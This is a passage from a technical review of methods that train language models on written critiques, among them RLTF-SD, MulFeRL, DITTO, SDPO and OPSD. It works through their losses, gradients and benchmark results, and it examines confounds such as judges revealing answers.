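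Real revisions would get much smaller weights. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for high-school students, Song and colleagues measured an average gap of only 0.13 per token between the log-probabilities with and without the critique. Over a whole answer, the gap averaged 142, which corresponds to a weight of about 10⁻⁶². Almost every revision would have a negligible effect on the update, and a rare one with a large weight would dominate it. The correction would also cancel much of the critique's help, since it gives the smallest weights to the revisions that the policy could not have found alone.

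RLTF-SD omits the weights and accepts the bias. Song and colleagues compared this with two ways of clipping extreme weights, on a logic puzzle and on mathematics, and found that training was unstable with both kinds of clipping. Without weights, the first-answer baseline did better than the revised-answer baseline, and fine-tuning on correct revisions did worse than both. The theory doesn't predict that the bias will be harmless, so these training curves are the only evidence for ignoring it.

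### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

The learner in the main experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge that wrote the critiques was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Song and colleagues trained on three kinds of generated puzzle, with 19,800 training examples and 200 test examples of each. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. In Binary Matrix, it has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it has to find a route around obstacles.

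For mathematics, the researchers used two training sets, DAPO and DeepMath, and tested on AIME24 and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives unaided accuracy.

| Test (training set) | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 |
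| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

The multi-turn column is the most informative comparison, because multi-turn GRPO also received critiques from the same judge during training. On Knights and Knaves, RLTF-SD scored 45 points higher, far more than chance could produce with 200 test puzzles. Access to critiques was evidently not enough on that task, and training also had to teach the policy to produce the revised answers without critiques. On Binary Matrix, where multi-turn GRPO already transfers well, RLTF-SD led by less than 3 points.

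The gains in mathematics are small. RLTF-SD scored 2 to 4 points higher than single-turn GRPO on MATH500. On AIME24, it solved about nine-tenths of a problem more than the better GRPO policy with DAPO, and a quarter of a problem more with DeepMath. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help more on the puzzles because the training and test puzzles are so alike.

The accuracy of answers revised after a critique supports that reading. On MATH500, the untrained model's score rose from 0.376 to 0.583 when it could revise after a critique. After RLTF-SD training on DAPO, the score still rose from 0.548 to 0.725, a gain of about 18 points, compared with 21 before training. On Knights and Knaves, a critique raised the trained policy's score by about 9 points, from 0.802 to 0.896. One procedure solves every Knights and Knaves puzzle, so a policy that learns it no longer needs a critique to explain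 it, whereas a critique of a mathematical solution often concerns one wrong step in one problem.

For creative writing, the policy trained on story prompts from the LitBench dataset, and another model scored its stories from 1 to 10. RLTF-SD reached 8.80, compared with 6.83 for single-turn GRPO and 4.20 before training. But Feedback Descent, which improves the prompt without changing the weights, reached 8.25, so a better prompt may be enough to achieve much of the improvement. On WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing besides stories, the same RLTF-SD policy scored 6.71, compared with 6.29 for multi-turn GRPO and 5.30 for Feedback Descent.

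### What the judge gives away

The judge has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so its critiques may pass on knowledge as well as point out mistakes. It receives the problem and the learner's answer. Its instructions are to give concrete hints in fewer than 200 words, and they do not forbid stating the solution.

Song and colleagues print three critiques in their appendix, and two of them contain the answer. In the Shortest Path example, the learner had said the grid was impassable. The judge listed every cell on the way to the destination, and the learner converted the cells into moves in its revision. In the mathematics example, the learner had set up the problem correctly but made a mistake in the final addition. The judge wrote out the correct sum, 56,841, which was the answer.

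The third critique, on Knights and Knaves, only points out circular reasoning and recommends testing assumptions with truth tables. The revision identifies the liars correctly, and since the puzzle has only one solution, the grader would reward it. But its fourteen steps mention a truth table and a contradiction test and then state the result, without carrying out the deduction. RLTF-SD would make the whole text more probable, including the steps where the deduction is missing.

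Three examples are too few to tell how often the judge revealed answers. Leaked answers cannot directly explain high scores on new puzzles, because each puzzle has a different answer. But a critique that traces the full route is close to a worked solution, and training on revisions based on such critiques resembles distillation from a stronger model. The comparison with multi-turn GRPO shows that RLTF-SD makes better use of the judge's critiques, but it does not rule out this explanation, because both policies learned from the same judge. Varying the judge would show more clearly how much its knowledge matters.

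### MulFeRL and Critique-GRPO

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the feedback provider and forbids it to reveal the final answer or a full corrected solution. The policy first writes eight answers to each prompt without help. If some are right and some wrong, the method applies ordinary GRPO, and if all are right, it skips the prompt. If all eight are wrong, GRPO provides no learning signal, so the provider comments on the answers in pairs and merges its comments into one critique that names the main mistake and suggests how to fix it. The policy then writes eight new answers. The method allows at most two such rounds.

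Three things can happen after a critique:

- Some of the new answers are correct. GRPO compares them with each other.
- All of them are still wrong. The policy gets another round if one remains, and otherwise the prompt contributes nothing.
- All of them are correct. GRPO again has nothing to compare, and with a success rate of 0.95 this happens to the same 66 percent of groups as before.

MulFeRL deals with the last case by pairing each correct answer, y⁺, with a wrong answer from the round before, y⁻. The score s measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than a fixed reference model does, per token and with the prompt z that produced it:

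$$s(y;z)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid z)}\qquad\quad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\tau\big[s(y^+;z_t)-s(y^-;z_{t-1})-\gamma\big]\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, τ is a scaling constant and γ is an optional margin. Minimizing the loss raises the score of correct answers relative to wrong ones.

The important difference from RLTF-SD is that MulFeRL computes the probability of a correct revision with the critique still in the prompt. It never trains the policy to write that revision from the original prompt, although it can make failed first answers to that prompt less probable. Most of what the policy learns from critiques has to carry over to the original prompt through the shared weights, as in multi-turn GRPO.

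Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o providing the critiques. They compared MulFeRL with several other methods. One was Critique-GRPO (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adds revised answers to GRPO. In this rerun, it sampled seven first answers and one revision per prompt. Another was RLTF-FM (Song and colleagues), which trains the policy to predict the critique. The figures are unaided accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

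| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

MulFeRL led with a larger budget than the other reinforcement-learning methods. All of them used groups of eight, the same problems and the same number of steps, but MulFeRL could sample 16 additional answers for each prompt it failed, and it took more resources to train. The fairest comparison of feedback methods here is between Critique-GRPO and RLTF-FM, which had similar budgets and the same feedback provider. Critique-GRPO scored 3.7 points higher on one model and 0.9 higher on the other. RLTF-FM did not beat plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, although it beat GRPO on every task in Song and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues did not include RLTF-SD in this comparison.

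They then repeated the Qwen3-4B training with weaker providers. GRPO without critiques reached 61.2 percent.

| Feedback provider | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, smaller than the learner | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The learner before training | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 68.4% |

Critique-GRPO's entire gain over GRPO depended on critiques from a model stronger than the learner, and critiques from the small model hurt performance. MulFeRL kept about three-fifths of its gain when an untrained copy of the learner wrote the critiques, which is fairly good evidence that this kind of method can work without outside knowledge.

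Some of the remaining gain may come from extra attempts, however. When Li and colleagues removed the additional rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME24 fell from 24 to 16 percent, the same as with GRPO. But this removed both the critiques and the retries. Separating their effects would require a run in which the policy gets the same number of retries without critiques.

### Simulating people

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* applies similar training to tasks such as negotiating in character or writing the next message a user would send. Much of the reward in these tasks is a matter of judgement, whereas in mathematics a grader can check an answer against the correct one. The paper's model, DITTO, starts from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and learns from critiques by GPT-5-nano.

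DITTO uses a third baseline. It puts the G first answers and their G revisions into one group and subtracts the average of all 2G rewards:

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j}-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{2G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,(r_{i,0}+r_{i,1})$$

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rewards of the first and revised answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the group. If a quarter of the first answers and 95 percent of the revisions are correct, μ is 0.6. A correct revision then gets 0.4 and a failed first answer gets −0.6, before division by σ. The signal vanishes only if all first answers and revisions get the same reward. The loss uses the probabilities of both kinds of answer given the original prompt, so DITTO, like RLTF-SD, does not correct for the revisions having come from a different prompt.

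Like RLTF-SD, DITTO also trains the model to write revised answers with the critique in view. The experiments suggest that this keeps the revisions improving, so the policy can keep learning from them. On Sotopia, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns, revisions scored higher than first answers throughout DITTO's training, by a growing margin. Without the extra training for revisions, the margin grew at first and then shrank, and the policy's own progress levelled off.

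Without critiques at test time, DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model. It beat GRPO on eight tasks. The largest gains were from 0.47 to 0.61 on choosing the reply that matches a person's style, and from 0.82 to 0.93 on a test of false beliefs. It did slightly worse on literary role play and on predicting schoolchildren's mistakes. The researchers generally scored only 100 test items per task, which is too few to interpret differences of a few points. On Sotopia, DITTO also did better than a variant that computes advantages the way RLTF-SD does, but one benchmark is not enough to tell which baseline is preferable.

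GPT-5-nano averaged only 0.469 on the same tasks and beat DITTO on just one, the schoolchildren's mistakes, by 0.58 to 0.56, so a more knowledgeable judge is unlikely to explain these gains. However, its critiques do contain information about what the scoring rewards. The critique of one negotiation listed "warmth, trust, and clarity" as the basis for the relationship score and described what a higher-scoring conversation would include. GPT-5-nano was also the judge in all the experiments except the literary role play, so some of the improvement on tasks like Sotopia may come from learning what this judge scores highly. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether the simulated people had become more lifelike.

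## Scoring each token with the critique in view

ILF and RLTF-SD train on revised answers. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues proposed in January 2026, uses the original answer instead. It puts the critique in the model's prompt and recomputes the probability of each token in that answer. A token that becomes much less probable is probably a mistake, and the update makes the model less likely to write it when no critique is present.

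### One update

1. The policy writes several answers to the prompt x, usually eight.
2. The environment returns feedback f on each answer, such as an error message.
3. A template combines x and f into a longer prompt. The same model, now acting as the self-teacher, reads this prompt followed by the original answer y and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position.
4. The update moves the policy's probabilities, computed from x alone, towards the self-teacher's.

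In step 3, the self-teacher only scores existing text. A language model can do this in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating text token by token. The extra time is therefore often negligible, although it can matter for small models that write short answers.

The template leaves out the original answer, so when the self-teacher scores a token, its input includes only the part of the answer before that token. In one training example, Qwen3-8B wrote a program that tried to add numbers and text. The interpreter reported a type error, the line number and the input that caused it. With this report in the prompt, the self-teacher can lower the probability of the faulty line. In another example, the model had used a Python set, which does not keep its elements in order. After the feedback, the self-teacher gave a higher probability to a dictionary, which does, even though it was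 not given a solution.

### The loss and its gradient

Let π be the policy's distribution over the next token and q the self-teacher's. The loss adds up their divergence over the T positions of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\,q(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,]\big)$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes the optimizer treat the self-teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by moving the self-teacher towards the policy, which would teach the model to ignore critiques.

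For a single position, with v running over all possible next tokens, the derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}=\sum_v \nabla\pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}+\sum_v\nabla\pi(v)$$

The second part is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the direction that reduces the loss is

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}\big[A_t(v)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big],\qquad A_t(v)=\log\frac{q(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

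This has the form of a reinforcement-learning update in which each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

In an example with invented probabilities, the answer contains `range(1, n + 1)` and the critique is "Don't include n". After `range(1, n`, the policy gives ` + 1` a probability of 0.6 and the closing bracket 0.4, while the self-teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage of ` + 1` is therefore ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and that of the bracket is ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. The critique barely changes the probability of the word `return`, so its advantage is close to zero.

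GRPO would give `return` and ` + 1` the same advantage. SDPO also assigns an advantage to tokens the policy did not write. Here the bracket gets a positive advantage, so the policy can learn from a failed answer what to write instead.

The loss contains no reward. Writing H for the entropy, or randomness, of a distribution, each divergence equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}[\log q(v)]-H(\pi)$$

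Minimizing this divergence maximizes a reward of log q(v) for each token plus the policy's entropy. The policy therefore learns to write what the model would write when given the critique, whether or not that is correct. The update would be just as large if the user did want n in the list. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the expected reward, and that misleading feedback may prevent learning.

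The gradient also leaves out the effect of early tokens on what the policy writes later. The researchers tried a version that includes it and found no measurable gain.

### The slowly changing self-teacher

The self-teacher's weights could simply be the policy's current ones, but then every update to the policy would also change its target. In the main experiments, the self-teacher has its own weights, θ′, which follow the policy's at a distance:

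$$\theta'\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta'+\alpha\,\theta$$

With α at 0.01, the value for programming tasks, the initial weights still account for about 45 percent of the average after 80 updates. A second option leaves the weights alone and mixes the probabilities of the initial and current self-teachers:

$$q\;\propto\;q_{\text{initial}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;q_{\text{current}}^{\,\alpha}$$

The first option needs memory for another set of weights, and the second needs another scoring pass.

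On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, the policy's best accuracy in the first 90 steps was 36.1 percent when the self-teacher used the current weights, and that training run eventually broke down. The best accuracy was 48.8 percent with a self-teacher that never changed, 49.3 percent with averaged weights and 50.6 percent with mixed probabilities. The self-teacher therefore has to change slowly, if at all. The differences among the last three options are not much larger than their standard errors, which run from 0.3 to 0.9 points.

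Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory. SDPO keeps only the policy's K most probable tokens and combines the rest into one remainder, with K set to 20 for programming and 100 for the science tasks. If the self-teacher favours a token outside the policy's top K, the update can raise the probability of the remainder as a whole but cannot single out that token. This could matter when a critique calls for something the policy almost never generates.

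### Science and tool use, with successful answers as feedback

One set of experiments used multiple-choice science questions and a task in which the model must choose the right call to a software tool. The graders marked answers only as right or wrong, so for a failed answer, the self-teacher's prompt contained a successful answer that the policy had written to the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. This is evidence for token-by-token scoring, but not for critiques, since none of the feedback commented on a failed answer.

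Results also differ widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The accuracies below are the highest that Hübotter and colleagues reached within five hours of training, with the best settings chosen separately for each task and model. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the numbers of test questions.

| Task (test questions) | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
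|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (210) | 74.5% | 80.9% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics (80) | 74.5% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 71.4% |
| Biology (50) | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science (94) | 77.1% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Tool use (68) | 68.1% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

Chemistry and physics account for nearly all of the gain. SDPO did worse in biology with both models, although a three-point difference on 50 questions is only one or two answers. SDPO was also fast where it worked well. On chemistry with Olmo3-7B, it took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours. Its answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average (256 tokens against 821 with Qwen3-8B), which the researchers attribute to less circular reasoning.

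Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B with the same data and 200 training steps per method. SDPO averaged 71.6 percent and GRPO 65.8 percent, and SDPO scored higher on every task except tool use. Two groups have therefore found an advantage for SDPO over GRPO on these tasks.

They also found a weakness. GRPO learns most from questions that the policy answers correctly about half the time, while SDPO's updates are about equally large for easy and hard questions. They multiplied each question's loss by a weight based on p, the share of its answers that were correct:

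$$w=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Weighting each question by how mixed its answers are raised SDPO's average from 71.6 to 74.8 percent. The weight is 0.5 when half of the answers are correct and zero when all or none are. Ignoring questions with no correct answer does no harm in these experiments, because there is no successful answer to show the self-teacher. If the feedback were error messages, the same weight would exclude the questions on which critiques could help most.

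### LiveCodeBench, with interpreter feedback

On LiveCodeBench, the feedback did comment on the failed program. The interpreter returned error messages, or the input, output and expected output of a failed test. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 percent of the problems before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO and 48.8 percent after SDPO. However, the prompt template replaces the interpreter's report with a correct program whenever the policy has written one for that problem. The result combines the two kinds of feedback, and a separate comparison over the first 60 training steps shows what each contributed:

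| Contents of the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter's report | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct program by the policy | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The first column gives the self-teacher's accuracy when it writes its own answers with the feedback in view, and the second gives unaided accuracy. Interpreter reports alone raised unaided accuracy by 12 points over the untrained model, which is the most direct evidence here that a policy can absorb critiques in this way. But they did not beat the 41.2 percent that GRPO reached within 80 steps. Adding the reports to the correct programs brought another 5.7 points. Since the template uses reports only when no correct program exists, that gain presumably comes from problems that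 the whole group failed.

Including the original answer in the self-teacher's prompt made things worse. The self-teacher tended to repeat that answer, and 30 percent of its new programs produced the same interpreter output as the failed one, compared with 10 percent when the prompt left the answer out. The trained policy's answers also became less varied.

SDPO's gain came partly from the information in the feedback and partly from where the update applied it. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, as in GRPO, SDPO still beat GRPO. It did even better with separate advantages for many possible tokens at each position.

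They also tried something close to ILF, fine-tuning the policy on correct programs that the initial self-teacher wrote. This reached 42.7 percent, six points below SDPO. It also reduced the average score on four tests of other abilities from 43.5 to 41.4, while SDPO reduced it to 42.4. Rescoring the policy's own answers thus worked better than imitating the self-teacher's.

All these scores come from the 131 problems the policy trained on. Training used a random half of each problem's unit tests, and validation used the full set. The scores therefore show that the policy improved on problems it had practised. Other researchers have since tested SDPO on unseen problems. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5 percent on the public leaderboard, is also uneven because the policy had practised these problems.

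### Dependence on model size

SDPO is limited by how well the self-teacher interprets the feedback. With Qwen3 models on LiveCodeBench, its lead over GRPO was small at 0.6 billion parameters and much larger at 8 billion. With the older Qwen2.5 series, SDPO beat GRPO at 7 billion parameters but did worse at 1.5 billion. A small model often fails to connect an error message with the token that caused it, so the advantages it computes are less reliable.

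Rewards can make up for some of this. Hübotter and colleagues combined the two advantages:

$$A=\lambda A^{\text{GRPO}}+(1-\lambda)A^{\text{SDPO}}$$

With λ at 0.9, the mixture did much better than SDPO alone on the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter model. The mixture is probably the safer choice when it is unclear how well a model understands its feedback.

### Training on a single problem at test time

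SDPO can also run on one hard problem until it finds a solution. The policy writes 16 programs, updates its weights using the interpreter's reports, and tries again. Before the first success, GRPO would learn nothing, while SDPO learns only from these critiques because it has no correct programs to show the self-teacher.

The researchers selected 19 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than half of its sets of 64 attempts. Nine were very hard, solved in fewer than 3 percent of sets. The table shows how often each approach found a solution within 2,750 attempts. In the multi-turn approach, the weights stay fixed and earlier feedback remains in the prompt until it no longer fits.

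| Approach | All 19 problems | Nine very hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 78% | 53.2% |
| Repeated sampling from the untrained model | 72.3% | 41.5% |
| Multi-turn | 68.4% | 35.6% |

SDPO solved one problem that neither of the other approaches solved. The abstract's figure of a third as many attempts is for reaching a 22 percent chance of success on the very hard problems. On those problems, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts, compared with 2,180 for repeated sampling, with failed runs counted as 2,750. Across all 19 problems, it was faster than repeated sampling on ten, slower on seven and about equal on two.

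When the initial self-teacher wrote new programs with the feedback in view, it failed every time on 15 of the 19 problems. On those 15 problems, ILF and RLTF-SD would have had no correct revisions to learn from. SDPO could still make progress, because recognizing that a token is wrong is easier than writing a complete solution. This experiment does not measure unaided accuracy, though, because the policy keeps receiving critiques of the problem it has to solve.

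### On-Policy Self-Distillation

The same month, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a closely related method for mathematics, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). Its privileged information is a worked solution from a dataset, not a critique. The student writes an answer to the problem, and the self-teacher scores it after reading the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The solution is the same whatever the student wrote, so the self-teacher has to find the student's mistakes itself.

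OPSD also puts the teacher first in the divergence, averaged over the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,y^*,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where y* is the worked solution. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) calls this order forward KL and describes it as "mass-covering", because the student has to give some probability to everything the teacher considers likely.

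The order matters most when the student almost never writes the right token. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token, and the gradient with respect to the score of token v is

$$\text{teacher first: }\;\pi(v)-q(v)\qquad\qquad \text{student first: }\;\pi(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Suppose the self-teacher gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.9, as before. If the student gives it 0.4, the gradients are similar in size, 0.50 with the teacher first and 0.62 with the student first. If the student gives it only 0.01, they are 0.89 and 0.07. The student-first gradient is so small because that version weights each token by the student's probability. A critique recommending something the policy rarely does would therefore take effect more slowly with the student first.

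Zhao and colleagues compared the orders on AIME25, another mathematics competition, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy was 36.7 percent before training. After 100 steps, it rose to 41.1 percent with the teacher first and fell to 35.0 percent with the student first. It reached 39.0 percent with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric mixture of the two. SDPO's programming runs put the student first and its science runs used the symmetric mixture, so the best choice may depend on the task and other settings. The name OPSD has since come to be used more loosely. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to methods that put the student first and counts environment feedback as a possible kind of privileged information.

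In OPSD, the self-teacher keeps the model's initial weights. It also runs in Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces long, self-questioning reasoning, while the student answers directly. Their predictions therefore differ strongly on words such as "wait" and "maybe". In the smallest model, the average divergence was 0.85 on such words and 0.14 on mathematical terms. To keep style from dominating the loss, OPSD caps how much each possible token can add to it.

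The cap can also remove useful corrections. In the invented example, with the student's probability back at 0.4, the closing bracket adds 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.73 to the teacher-first divergence. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) uses a cap of 0.05, and a capped term has no gradient. Only the term for ` + 1` would still affect the update. That term shrinks as ` + 1` becomes more probable, so the update would make the student more likely to write ` + 1`, which is the wrong direction. According to the same study, the difference in modes gives the student something to imitate even when the self-teacher is given no solution.

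The table gives average accuracy on three competition tests. For GRPO and the last row, Zhao and colleagues report the best result on each test during training.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best result | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
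| OPSD, best result | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning on correct solutions made all three models worse, as fine-tuning on MBPP's programs did in the ILF study. OPSD avoided that loss by using the same solutions to score the models' own answers. But only the smallest model gained much, and after a fixed 100 steps the two larger ones scored below GRPO's best results. OPSD's clearer advantage is that it generated less text, with one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000. Training for more than 100 steps could make accuracy collapse, and Zhao and colleagues expect the method to fail on problems so hard that the model cannot understand the solution it is given.

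## Learning from the critique's own words

SDPO uses a critique to rescore an answer, but it doesn't train the policy to write the critique. Other methods train on the critique's text more directly. Some train the policy to write it, some condition the policy on a comment in the prompt, and some convert the critique into rewards or comparisons.

### Predicting the critique

RLTF-FM, where FM stands for feedback modeling, is the second method that Song and colleagues propose. It combines Weston's forward prediction with reinforcement learning. A template shows the policy a prompt and an answer and asks for a critique, and the policy learns to reproduce what the feedback provider wrote:

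$$\ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}-\log \pi\big(c_h\mid \text{template}(x_h,y_h)\big)\Big]$$

This loss is an addition to multi-turn GRPO, so training as a whole maximizes

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi)$$

with λ at 0.2 in the experiments. The loss treats the answer as fixed text. It therefore trains the policy to write better critiques and has no direct effect on which answers it gives. Any benefit to first answers has to come through the weights that the two tasks share.

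This separation helps when a critique is mistaken or depends on one person's taste. Suppose one user in ten complains when a program's list includes n. The policy can lower its loss by assigning "Don't include n" a 10 percent probability after such a program. Fine-tuning on revised answers would instead train it to leave out n.

### Why prediction might improve the answers

Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques trains parts of the model's internal representation that sparse rewards hardly reach. They analyse a simplified policy that turns each prompt and answer into a vector, z(x, y), and scores the answer with a linear function of that vector:

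$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\tau\, b\cdot z(x,y)\big)$$

Here b is a fixed vector, τ is a constant, and training changes the function z. The analysis covers only early training, when the distribution of the policy's answers has barely changed.

Rewards have two weaknesses in this setting. The first is that successes are rare. Let ε₀ be the share of answers that are correct, R the reward, and g the gradient of log π along one direction in the space of weights. Failed answers contribute nothing to R·g, so the ratio of signal to noise is

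$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[R\,g]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R^2g^2]}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[g\mid R=1]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2\mid R=1]}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}$$

It takes on the order of 1/ε₀ answers to find out whether to move forwards or backwards along that direction. At the untrained Llama model's accuracy, that is about 17 answers for Knights and Knaves and 1,000 for Binary Matrix, ignoring constant factors. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, barely helps, because it raises the limit only to √ε₀/(1 − ε₀).

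More data would solve that problem but not the second one, which is that the few successful answers may all push the representation in similar directions. Song and colleagues define a low-signal subspace of directions in which the squared gradient of successful answers averages at most η. Within that subspace, even the exact reward gradient at the start of training has a length of at most ε₀√η. If the policy needs to change in those directions, learning from rewards alone stalls until the policy's answers change.

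Critiques also come with failed answers, so the factor ε₀ disappears. Consider the critique that called one Knights and Knaves solution circular. To predict such comments, a model has to represent whether a step assumes its own conclusion, and it can learn to do so from wrong solutions. Let Δ be how far T critique-prediction updates move the representation within the low-signal subspace. The theorem states that

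$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2=\rho^2\lambda^2\big(T\,v+T^2\,\|m\|^2\big)$$

where ρ is the step size, m is the average update in that subspace and v is the variance of the updates there. The proof that this movement is substantial rests on two assumptions. One is that m is not zero, meaning that the model's predicted critiques differ systematically from the real ones in a way that involves these directions. The other, which Song and colleagues call coverage, is that the updates vary in every direction of the subspace.

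These assumptions are close to the conclusion they are meant to support. The term with v also measures only random movement, which would remain even if the updates averaged out to zero. Comments unrelated to the answers could satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem does not distinguish useful critiques from noise. Song and colleagues say that they do not prove any improvement in reward. They also compute the critique updates only at the initial weights, whereas their bound for rewards uses the weights as they change. The theory gives a plausible reason why prediction could help, but the case for the method depends on the experiments.

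### Results beside GRPO

RLTF-FM differs from multi-turn GRPO only in its added loss for predicting critiques. Both methods received critiques from the same Qwen3 judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of that loss. First-answer scores measure performance without a critique, while revised answers are written after the judge's critique. LitBench and WritingBench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test (training set) | Multi-turn GRPO, first answer | RLTF-FM, first answer | Multi-turn GRPO, revised | RLTF-FM, revised |
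|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.352 | 0.880 | 0.636 | 0.910 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| Shortest Path | 0.384 | 0.905 | 0.836 | 0.976 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.523 | 0.567 | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.578 | 0.636 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.142 | 0.250 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| LitBench | 6.41 | 8.40 | 8.02 | 8.60 |
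| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.39 | – | – |

Adding the loss raised first-answer accuracy by more than 50 points on two puzzles and by 4 to 6 points on MATH500. RLTF-FM also did better than RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and on MATH500, but it did worse on both writing tests and about the same on AIME24.

These gains may come from training on a stronger model's solutions rather than from the mechanism in the theory. When the judge's critique gives away the answer, learning to predict the critique amounts to fine-tuning on such a solution. RLTF-FM had weaker results in the MulFeRL study, which did not allow the feedback provider to reveal answers. This is consistent with the explanation, although that study also used different models and tasks.

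### Critique Fine-Tuning

Wang and colleagues introduced Critique Fine-Tuning (CFT) in 2025. It uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write a critique when given a problem and an attempted answer. At test time, the model gets only the problem and has to solve it. The critique is the only training target and CFT has no reinforcement-learning term, so no part of the loss trains the model to write solutions.

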